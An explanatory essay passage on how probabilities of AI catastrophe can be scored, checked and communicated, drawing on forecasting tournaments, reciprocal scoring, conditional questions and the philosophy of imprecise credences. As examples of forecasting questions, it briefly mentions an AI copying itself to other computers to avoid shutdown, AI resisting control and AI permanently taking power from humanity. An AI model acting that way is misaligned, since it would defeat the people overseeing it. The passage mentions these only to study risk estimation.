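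The numbers are so large because G's mistake is both rare and cheap. Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. Only 1% of events have a true probability below the floor, and for those the expected Brier penalty is (ε − *p*)², which is at most 0.0001. Averaged over all questions, G's score is worse by ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Under the logarithmic rule the average gap is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Meanwhile, luck makes individual scores vary a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so after *N* forecasts the remaining noise is about √(0.1/*N*). To make that noise smaller than the gap, *N* must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. (They leave out constant factors, which would raise the totals to roughly 2 billion and 2 trillion.)

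The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the thought experiment's assumption that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Almost all the noise therefore comes from questions on which they would have given the same probability. F might lose just by getting more coin tosses or by being unlucky on them.

Tournaments usually avoid this by asking everyone the same questions. Then F and G get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those questions cancels completely. On a question whose true probability *p* is below the floor, G's Brier score minus F's is:

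- ε² − *p*² if the event doesn't happen, so that F wins slightly
- ε² − *p*² − 2(ε − *p*) if it does, so that G wins by more

The average of this gap is (ε − *p*)², and its variance is close to 4*p*(ε − *p*)². Over all questions, including the 99% where the gap is zero, the average is still ε³/3, but the variance is about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average gap has to be 1.645 times its standard error. This requires *N* = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)², or about 8.1/ε², which is 81,000 questions. Under the logarithmic rule, the average and variance of the gap are both about ε²/4, and the same steps give 10.8/ε², or 108,000 questions.

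| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Of these, true chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 100 million | about 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier | about 1 trillion | about 81,000 | about 810 |

Someone testing for this particular fault could skip the other 99% of the questions, so about a thousand would be enough. Simple counting gives a similar answer. Among 810 events with true chances spread evenly below 1%, about four should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply about eight. F wins unless roughly eight or more happen, and the chance of that is about 5%.

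Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. If none of 300 independent events of that kind happened, the 1% forecast would look doubtful, because the chance of that result would be only 5% if the forecast were right. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes people's general tendency to overestimate the chances of rare events as an established finding.

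A thousand rare-event questions is still a lot, and a small error in either direction barely affects a Brier score. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that current scoring doesn't sufficiently penalise forecasters who ignore unlikely disasters, which is the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. It describes forecasting as proven for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, a range that includes Lina Khan's 15% but not LEAP's 0.3% and 2%.

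### Telling 15% from 2%

Most public arguments about AI figures concern larger gaps than the one between F and G. If two forecasters answer the same questions, one always giving the true probability *p* and the other always giving *q*, the same method shows that the number of questions needed under the Brier score is about 10.8 × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*)².

| True probability | Rival forecast | Questions needed |
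|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | about 260 |
| 15% | 17% | about 3,400 |
| 0.3% | 1% | about 660 |
| 2% | 15% | about 25 |

The first row is a fairly exact answer to Mark Lowenthal about 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 chances. The tournament's 380 questions would have been enough to tell the two apart if every question had been of that kind. The second row shows why nobody should expect a track record to justify distinguishing 15% from 17%.

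In the last row, the formula gives only 13 questions, but it is unreliable when so few events happen. Counting the possible outcomes directly gives about 25. With 25 questions, the forecaster who says 2% scores better than the one who says 15% unless three or more of the events happen. If 2% is right, the chance of that is only 1.3%. The test is less good at detecting a forecast that is too low. If 15% is right, nearly four events should happen on average, but the forecaster who says 15% would score better only about three times in four.

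Twenty-five questions is a tiny sample in forecasting research. For AI catastrophe, though, it would require 25 recorded cases of a civilisation building very powerful AI, with outcomes that don't depend on one another. We have one case, and it is unfinished. Researchers could collect hundreds of resolved questions about smaller AI harms, such as accidents or cyberattacks above some level of damage, but skill at forecasting those might not carry over to extinction. This is the reference class problem again, which Narayanan and Kapoor list separately from their calculation. It is the better of the two arguments, because the obstacle to checking a 15% estimate is a shortage of comparable questions, which no scoring rule can fix.

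### What carries over to AI figures

The tournament supports the claim that people can distinguish probabilities more finely than official phrases do. This held across regions and topics, and it would be odd if a person who could distinguish a 5% chance of a coup from a 15% chance couldn't do the same for AI. Someone who says 15% may well believe something different from someone who says 5%, even though both forecasts count as "very unlikely" under Directive 203.

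Replacing a number with a phrase can't add information, because anyone who has the number can work out the phrase, and it loses the exact number. Rounding did improve some of the lowest forecasts in the tournament, but only because it offset overconfidence, which the outcomes had revealed. A reader who knows about such a bias can correct the original number directly. For AI figures, nobody knows whether they are too high or too low. Rounding to seven equal bands would more than triple LEAP's 2% without any new evidence about AI.

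The finding that differences between forecasts matched differences in the world doesn't carry over to a question that never resolves. Friedman and colleagues could establish it only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and the results varied from person to person. Someone might base a probability of AI catastrophe on their mood and a few alarming headlines. They might hold it sincerely, and more precisely than any phrase could express, and it could still carry no information about the danger. If they forecast coups the same way, checking a few dozen forecasts against outcomes would probably be enough to expose a large error.

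Khan's 15% could be a figure of that sort or a very good one. A defender who cites the tournament as evidence that it is good would need to show that whatever made people accurate about North Korean missiles also works on AI catastrophe. The closest test so far is the 2022 tournament, where more and less accurate forecasters gave much the same range of answers about the end of the century.

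## Ways to check a forecast without its outcome

Nobody can score a forecast of a 15% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 until that year, unless the catastrophe happens sooner. Researchers have instead paid forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, checked their forecasts of nearer events, and asked them to say in advance what would change their minds. A forecaster can do well on some of these checks just by agreeing with other people or being consistent. To show that the difference between 2% and 15% carries information, a check has to favour one figure over the other for reasons connected with the danger itself.

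### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward forecasts on questions that may never resolve. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into teams that work separately. They pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Suppose that median is 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. A forecast of 2% misses it by one percentage point, and a forecast of 15% misses it by 12. The payment falls with the square of the distance, so the person who said 15% loses 144 times as much as the person who said 2%.

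According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this should produce accurate forecasts, and not just popular ones, because if all the teams expect one another to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also agree on an answer other than their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero, or do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They would win the same prize in each case, and no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they have to do it too in order to match her.

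This solution assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. That might be true for pandemics, but when sceptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks on the AI question in 2023, they still gave probabilities of 0.12% and 20% respectively. If careful people disagree that much, Bob can't work out Anna's answer from his own research, and he would do better to find out which group she belongs to.

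Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of competing for $100 prizes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters competed on accuracy. In the table, an error of zero is the average for the people without an accuracy prize, and lower numbers are better.

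| What the prize depended on | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Closeness to the real outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people who tried to give the true answer, and both groups did better than people with no reason to try. The people who tried to give the true answer did slightly better on a measure that also scored the ranges people gave.

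The result is encouraging, but the superforecasters in this study were forecasting events a few weeks away, with a prize for being right. Anyone who predicted their forecasts well was therefore likely to be close to the truth too. On extinction, the panel could only try to predict another panel's forecasts, with no outcome to check either against.

A second study came closer to that situation. In summer 2020, two teams totaling 22 skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as closing schools or requiring masks. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths with no new policy, and those forecasts could later be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The US reported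 almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The 2020 total was near the 75th percentile of the range the forecasters gave, so they hadn't ruled it out. Still, most of them had forecast too few deaths, and a prize for agreement gave them no reason to correct that shared error.

Shared mistakes are the method's main weakness. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so that individual errors cancel out. If all the forecasters have read the same persuasive but misleading arguments that make AI catastrophe look three times as likely as it is, their forecasts will agree just as closely and win the same prizes.

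The method also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has the information would earn more by using it. But an employee of an AI company may have seen test results that each outsider has perhaps a 0.1% chance of learning about. The chance that all 50 miss those results is about 95%, so the employee would earn more by ignoring them.

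Published medians make the problem worse, because a forecaster could look up the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, and copy whichever fits the other team. The choice of panel would also determine which AI forecast scores better. An answer of 2% would score better than 15% against the superforecasters' 0.38%, but worse against the 25% median of the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026.

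The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Tetlock and two colleagues had proposed the method that year for existential risk generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views tended to give lower risk figures. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues add that people who thought the risk from AI was very high overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

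This could be evidence for the lower figures, since people who understand others' reasoning may also have good judgement. But people often assume that others think as they do. If everyone in a tournament did that, those nearest the median would predict it best, and people with unusual views would predict it badly even if their views were right.

### Answers more common than people expect

In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

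Suppose 100 people say whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below 10%. Thirty say above, but the average prediction was that 20 would. "Above" then scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and "below" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. The method encourages honesty because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. If they share starting assumptions, they should therefore expect their own view to be more common than the average prediction.

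Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method can reward people who hold a minority view. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which it made answers to online surveys more honest. It would help show whether people who say 15% in public believe it or say it to sound worried. But the method works equally well for questions of taste, which have no correct answer, so a good score would not show that 15% is a better estimate than 2%.

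### Forecasts that have already resolved

Researchers can also check forecasters on AI questions with early deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the four such questions on AI performance in the 2022 tournament. Three used standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

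| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely according to the experts. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, so the real ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1.

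The experts also expected faster change in climate technology, where that expectation made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI results may reflect who tends to expect change, which is an advantage when change comes quickly, more than who understands AI.

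Across all the resolved questions, the more accurate forecasters gave neither clearly higher nor clearly lower figures for risk by 2100.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

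| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
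| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. He says part of his error came from not knowing, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last, which often led him to choose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

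Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The medians were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills, but these errors were much smaller than Todd's underestimate on FrontierMath.

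None of these questions were about whether AI would do serious harm. A forecast of catastrophe depends on how likely people are to build extremely capable AI and how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe. Benchmark results mostly test the first. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If all of the 0.12% risk they estimated came from such AI, raising the 90% to 100% would increase the risk only to 0.13%. An earlier arrival might matter more, since people would have less time to prepare.

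According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics and the concerned experts also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. When the participants looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, near-term economic effects and most measures of AI ability mattered little.

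Todd's comparison includes a small example of how far AI's effects can lag behind its abilities. He and most other forecasters, including people who had badly underestimated the technology, correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Saying in advance what would change a figure

A forecaster can also say how their probability would change if a given event happened by a certain date. Suppose Dana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 15%, and Eli puts it at 2%. They consider whether independent testers will find, by 2030, that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Both think there is an 80% chance of such a finding if a catastrophe is going to happen by 2100, and 40% if it isn't.

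Dana's overall chance of the finding is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.46. Catastrophe accounts for 0.12 of that, so if the finding occurs, Dana's probability of catastrophe should rise from 15% to 0.12/0.46, or 26%. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, judged now | 15% | 2% |
| Testers report the finding by 2030 | 46% | 41% |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 26% | 3.9% |
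| Catastrophe, if they don't | 5.6% | 0.7% |

The answers in each column must be consistent with each other. Dana's present figure must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is: 0.46 × 26% + 0.54 × 5.6% = 15%. Someone who says 15% now, gives the finding a 50% chance, and would then move to either 30% or 10% has made a mistake, because the two later figures average 20%.

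A further check is possible in 2030. If the testers report the finding and Dana stays at 15% without having learned anything reassuring in the meantime, the figure never depended on the evidence Dana said it did.

The institute has tried to find good events for such questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimates of extinction. An event counted as informative if it would change those estimates a lot and had a reasonable chance of happening.

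The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. On their scale, a question would score 100% if its answer were as informative as learning whether extinction happens. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. Another, which scored 3.55%, asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something such as prevent at least 5% of adults from taking part in a national election. The best popular question scored 0.28%. A popular question about "human-machine intelligence parity", the subject of the Metaculus forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, scored 0.14%.

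The sample was only eight people, who had to make many difficult forecasts quickly. The scores also depend on what people expect to think later, and they may be wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the most informative questions to the public, so many more people can record how they expect their forecasts to change.

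People who disagree may also need different questions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post, points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so a list of events chosen by one side can miss what matters to the other. Similarly, in the 2023 collaboration, the concerned experts cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics cared most about deadly technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Learning from peers is reasonable, but it shares a weakness with reciprocal scoring, because a whole group can change its forecasts without any new evidence about AI.

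Most importantly, Dana and Eli can both pass every check. Their numbers are consistent, and each can update correctly in 2030. The finding would double the odds for both of them, leaving them as far apart in log-odds as before. Passing the checks would show that they both reason properly from their starting points, but not which starting point was better.

### Using near-term events to compare 2% with 15%

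The finding favours Dana's view over Eli's by 46 to 41, because Dana thought it slightly more likely than Eli did. Showing that 46% was a better forecast than 41% would take about 1,000 independent questions with a gap that small, by the formula for comparing two forecasters on the same questions.

The comparison becomes practical if people who give high and low probabilities of AI catastrophe also expect very different things in the next few years. If one group gave a typical warning sign a 40% chance and the other gave it 20%, about 40 to 65 independent questions would be enough to compare them. The 75 questions from the interviews would be plenty if they were independent, but many depend on the same progress in AI.

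Scoring forecasts of warning signs is the only one of these checks that could show, indirectly, that a difference between probabilities of AI catastrophe is informative. If people who give a 15% probability of catastrophe repeatedly made better forecasts of AI systems resisting control, and those forecasts followed from the same beliefs as their 15%, that would be a reason to take the higher figure more seriously. If the warning signs kept failing to appear, the 2% figure would become more credible.

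The evidence so far suggests that the two sides disagree too little about the near future for short-range questions to test their long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. In the 2023 collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert by only about 1.2 points. The institute adds that a single question could hardly narrow the gap much more, since people who knew of such a question would probably already disagree less.

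Most of the collaboration's questions will resolve in 2030. The institute expects to learn then which side was more accurate about the near future, but says it is an open question how far to trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

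## Single figures, ranges and what a decision needs

Most of the questions that might show which side of the AI debate forecasts better won't resolve until 2030, and governments, companies and donors have to act before then. Whether they should use numeric probabilities of AI catastrophe depends on two of the objections to them: that a single number misreports a belief that has no single value, and that people would decide better without the numbers.

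### Evidence that does not fix a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. He offers 54%, 91% and 18% as candidates and finds no reason to prefer any of them. Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, and there is no symmetry to reason from, as there is with an urn. Many philosophers accept that the evidence supports a range, perhaps 10% to 80%, and no particular number inside it, but Elga rejects that answer.

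The idea is at least a century old. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the kind people can't measure. In the same year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that for some pairs nobody can say which is larger. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", thought that beliefs based on little information should be indeterminate. The philosopher Mark Kaplan called the demand for exact credences "the sin of false precision".

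Isaac Levi's complaint is more fundamental than Mark Lowenthal's about gut feeling. A person might have a credence of exactly 0.15 but be unable to find it by introspection, in which case more careful thought would help. Levi had in mind someone who sees the evidence perfectly clearly and concludes that any number would be arbitrary. A better brain or a faster computer wouldn't help that person, because the evidence would be the same.

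Philosophers usually represent such a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. The person holds only the opinions that all the members share. If the members' figures for AI catastrophe run from 2% to 28%, the person thinks a catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six (about 17%). Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule, so the whole range moves.

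The philosopher James Joyce, who defends the use of ranges, argues that a single number can't show how much evidence a person has. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. Someone who knows nothing about another coin's bias may also say 50%. On Joyce's account, the first person's belief is exactly 50%, while the second person's spans the whole range from 0 to 100%.

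A defender of single numbers can point instead to resilience, which is how little a credence would be expected to move with more evidence or thought. Suppose someone starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. If the untested coin then lands heads once, their credence in heads on the next toss should rise from 50% to 67%. For the coin already tossed 100 times, one more head raises the credence only to 50.5%. The difference in evidence therefore appears in how much the person's credences change in response to new evidence.

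Resilience doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Daniel Ellsberg's version of this puzzle uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single set of credences fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Anyone who considers these choices reasonable has a reason to allow ranges.

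Exact inputs can also lead to a range. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that efforts to align AI fail and a 30% chance that efforts to oversee it fail, but has no idea how the two failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If oversight fails only when alignment does, the chance is 30%, and if the two never fail together, it is zero. These estimates are consistent with any figure from 0 to 30%, and choosing 15% means assuming independence.

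Ranges can be falsely precise too. Someone who can't choose between 14% and 15% may be just as unable to say why a range should start at 2% instead of 3%. A very wide range can also stop a person learning. If it runs from 0 to 100%, it still does after any evidence short of proof. The range represents a set of starting probabilities, and for any value in between, one of them was extreme enough to end up there after updating on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. A useful range for AI catastrophe therefore has to exclude some values at the start, and the evidence may not show which ones.

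Ranges are also hard to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters can do best only by stating what they believe. The lack of such a rule for ranges matters mainly for nearer-term AI questions, where organisers want to give forecasters a reason to be honest.

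### Elga's two bets

Someone who would buy a £1 ticket at 5p but sell it only at 20p faces no sure loss, so the Dutch book argument does not count against them. Elga argues that such a person can instead miss a sure gain. He imagines two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

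A bookmaker offers someone Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. The person knows from the start that both are coming, learns nothing about H in between and cares only about money. Whatever they think about H, refusing both bets is foolish, since taking both guarantees $5.

A person with a single credence *p* avoids this mistake. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars, so it is worth taking if *p* is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking if *p* is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one of the bets is always worth taking.

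With a range of 10–80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. The natural verdict is that each bet is optional, which would allow the person to refuse both. Levi accepted this consequence, but Elga thinks it is absurd.

Elga looks for a rule that would forbid refusing both bets while keeping the point of having a range. Using the midpoint, 45%, works for the bets, but it makes a ticket that pays $100 if H is true worth exactly $45, which brings back the arbitrary precision that the range was meant to avoid. Another rule would narrow the range to 60–80% once the person refuses Bet A, so that Bet B becomes attractive. By that rule, someone who chose to wear a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain. Elga also considers requiring people who refuse Bet A to take Bet B. But a person who cares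 only about money stands to gain or lose the same amounts from Bet B whether or not they refused Bet A, so Elga sees no reason why refusing Bet A should change whether they must take Bet B.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdrew his earlier claim that the maximin rule can allow people to refuse both bets. Under that rule, a person picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the bets. Someone who has taken Bet A will also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has an expected loss that could be as large as $5. Someone who has refused Bet A will also refuse Bet B. A person who foresees this is choosing at the outset between $5 and nothing, and so takes both bets.

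Elga points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. That would be strange advice for an official waiting for the results of an AI safety test. Mahtani has a more general objection. The rule depends on people being able to predict their own next choice, and she argues that someone with an imprecise credence will bet in an unstable, unpredictable way.

Other critics also deny that Elga established his conclusion, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no decision rule worked for ranges, that wouldn't show that beliefs expressed as ranges were faulty. People sometimes can't rank two valuable things, such as two careers, and this too causes trouble when they make choices in sequence, but few would conclude that one career must always be better or that the two must be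 exactly equal.

Even if Elga's argument is entirely right, it does little to settle which probability of AI catastrophe a reader should believe. He says explicitly that it allows two perfectly rational people to draw different exact credences from the same evidence, so one could say 2% and the other 15%.

The argument has practical consequences in effective altruism, where many donors try to compare the effects of their choices over centuries. Some participants argue that credences about such distant effects should be ranges instead of single figures. An action may then do more expected good than the alternative at some points in the range and less at others. They conclude that if this is true of nearly every choice, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another, which they call cluelessness.

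In recent online exchanges, one writer, persuaded by Elga's argument that credences should be sharp, sets the worry aside. Others defend imprecise credences by having people reason backwards from the last bet, as under maximin. Their opponents reply that only people with a range, rather than a sharp credence, ever need this foresight to overrule a choice that otherwise seems permissible. Another suggestion is that reluctance to act on flimsy credences may be an ethical attitude, in which case a theory of belief doesn't have to justify it.

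A donor might think that AI catastrophe has a 2–28% chance, and that safety research is a better use of money than malaria nets only if the chance is above 10%. The range doesn't settle which to fund, but the donor still has to choose. Keynes likewise observed in 1937 that people in business who have no basis for calculating the odds still have to act, and that they behave as if they had calculated them.

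### What a single number hides

Suppose Mara finds two theories about AI equally plausible. On one, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2%, and on the other it is 28%. Her credence is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.28, or 15%. Omar also says 15%, but he thinks of the danger as drawing a black ball from an urn of 100 balls, 15 of which are black, and no further study would tell him more about the urn.

If the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, Mara and Omar should accept the same bets and expect the same Brier score. Mara can't express her extra doubt by moving her number up or down, because that would only make it a worse forecast. Her number already accounts for her uncertainty about the probability, but only because she can give the theories weights.

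Mara and Omar would disagree if two separate civilisations both faced the danger they have in mind. Omar would give a 2.25% chance that both suffer a catastrophe (0.15²). Mara would give 3.9%, the average of 0.02² and 0.28², because the same theory would be right for both civilisations. If she learned that one had suffered a catastrophe, she would raise her figure for the other to 26%, while Omar would keep his at 15%. Humanity can't observe a second civilisation, but research that favoured one of Mara's theories would change her figure in the same way.

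An average can also come mostly from a few bad scenarios. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both equally likely. The four combinations give catastrophe a probability of 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, but three of the four are below 10%, and the worst one accounts for 81% of the average.

An essay entered in a 2022 competition on AI risk applied this reasoning to answers from 42 people in the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to an AI system permanently taking power from humanity. In each of 5,000 simulations, a program randomly picked one person's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers together.

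About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, but about 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more, and the simple average was roughly 15%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the drop to 1.6% comes from choosing a different kind of average. If the steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so allowing for uncertainty about each step can't lower the average. If the simulations were equally likely scenarios, the right credence for a single catastrophe would be close to 15%, and someone who bet as though it were 1.6% should expect to lose money. But the simulations may not be scenarios at all, since one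 simulation can combine an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about oversight, even if nobody in the survey believed both.

The spread is still useful for deciding what to study, in a way that a single figure such as 15% or 1.6% is not. The author found that the low-risk and high-risk simulations differed most clearly on whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. By that analysis, research on containing such a system would do more to separate the optimistic cases from the pessimistic ones than research on whether companies will have reasons to build it.

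### Attaching resilience to the figure

People who worry about sounding too exact often round their figures or replace them with words. Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks they should keep their best estimate and say how easily it would change. In one of his examples, someone gives an estimate of 0.37 and adds that another hour's thought would probably raise or lower it by a factor of two. A person can also compare their estimate with a better forecaster's, for instance by saying 12% and adding that a panel of superforecasters would probably give a figure between 0 and 45%.

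Lewis opposes rounding mainly because it discards information without showing how uncertain the forecaster is. "About 10%" could come from someone who can't tell 10% from 12% or from someone who can't tell it from 30%. Rounding also causes errors when other people use the figure. If a forecaster rounds a 12% risk to 10%, someone who uses the rounded figure to work out the value of famine relief will undervalue it by a sixth.

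He goes too far in saying that we shouldn't expect rounding to improve accuracy, because it did slightly improve the lowest forecasts on the median question in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. But he accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words. A friend going into town can say they will be back in about a quarter of an hour, rather than giving 13 minutes and a margin of error.

A statement about resilience has to be consistent with the present figure, just as Dana's and Eli's forecasts for 2030 have to be. If someone at 15% expects an hour's thought to either double the figure or halve it, they must think halving is twice as likely as doubling, because one third of 30% plus two thirds of 7.5% is 15%.

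People can also test such a statement without waiting until 2100, which makes it especially useful for AI catastrophe. A person who says that five more hours of work would change their 15% by less than a factor of two can do the work and see. Lewis suggests keeping a record of such predictions. If Liam Robins had predicted in 2025 that another year would change his 2.76% by no more than a factor of three, his 17.42% in 2026 would have shown that he had been too sure of his earlier estimate. A good record would show only that a person knows how stable their opinion is, since a stubborn person could correctly predict every time that they won't change their mind.

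The table shows four ways in which Mara could report her belief.

| What Mara says | What a listener learns | What the listener still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "A catastrophe is very unlikely." | 5–20%, if they know the US intelligence scale | her estimate, and how much evidence she has |
| "15%." | the odds to use in a bet or a calculation | how easily the figure would change |
| "Between 2% and 28%." | that she is very unsure | which end she thinks likelier |
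| "15%, but more research could well take me to 2% or 28%." | her odds and how far they might move | why the two theories give those figures |

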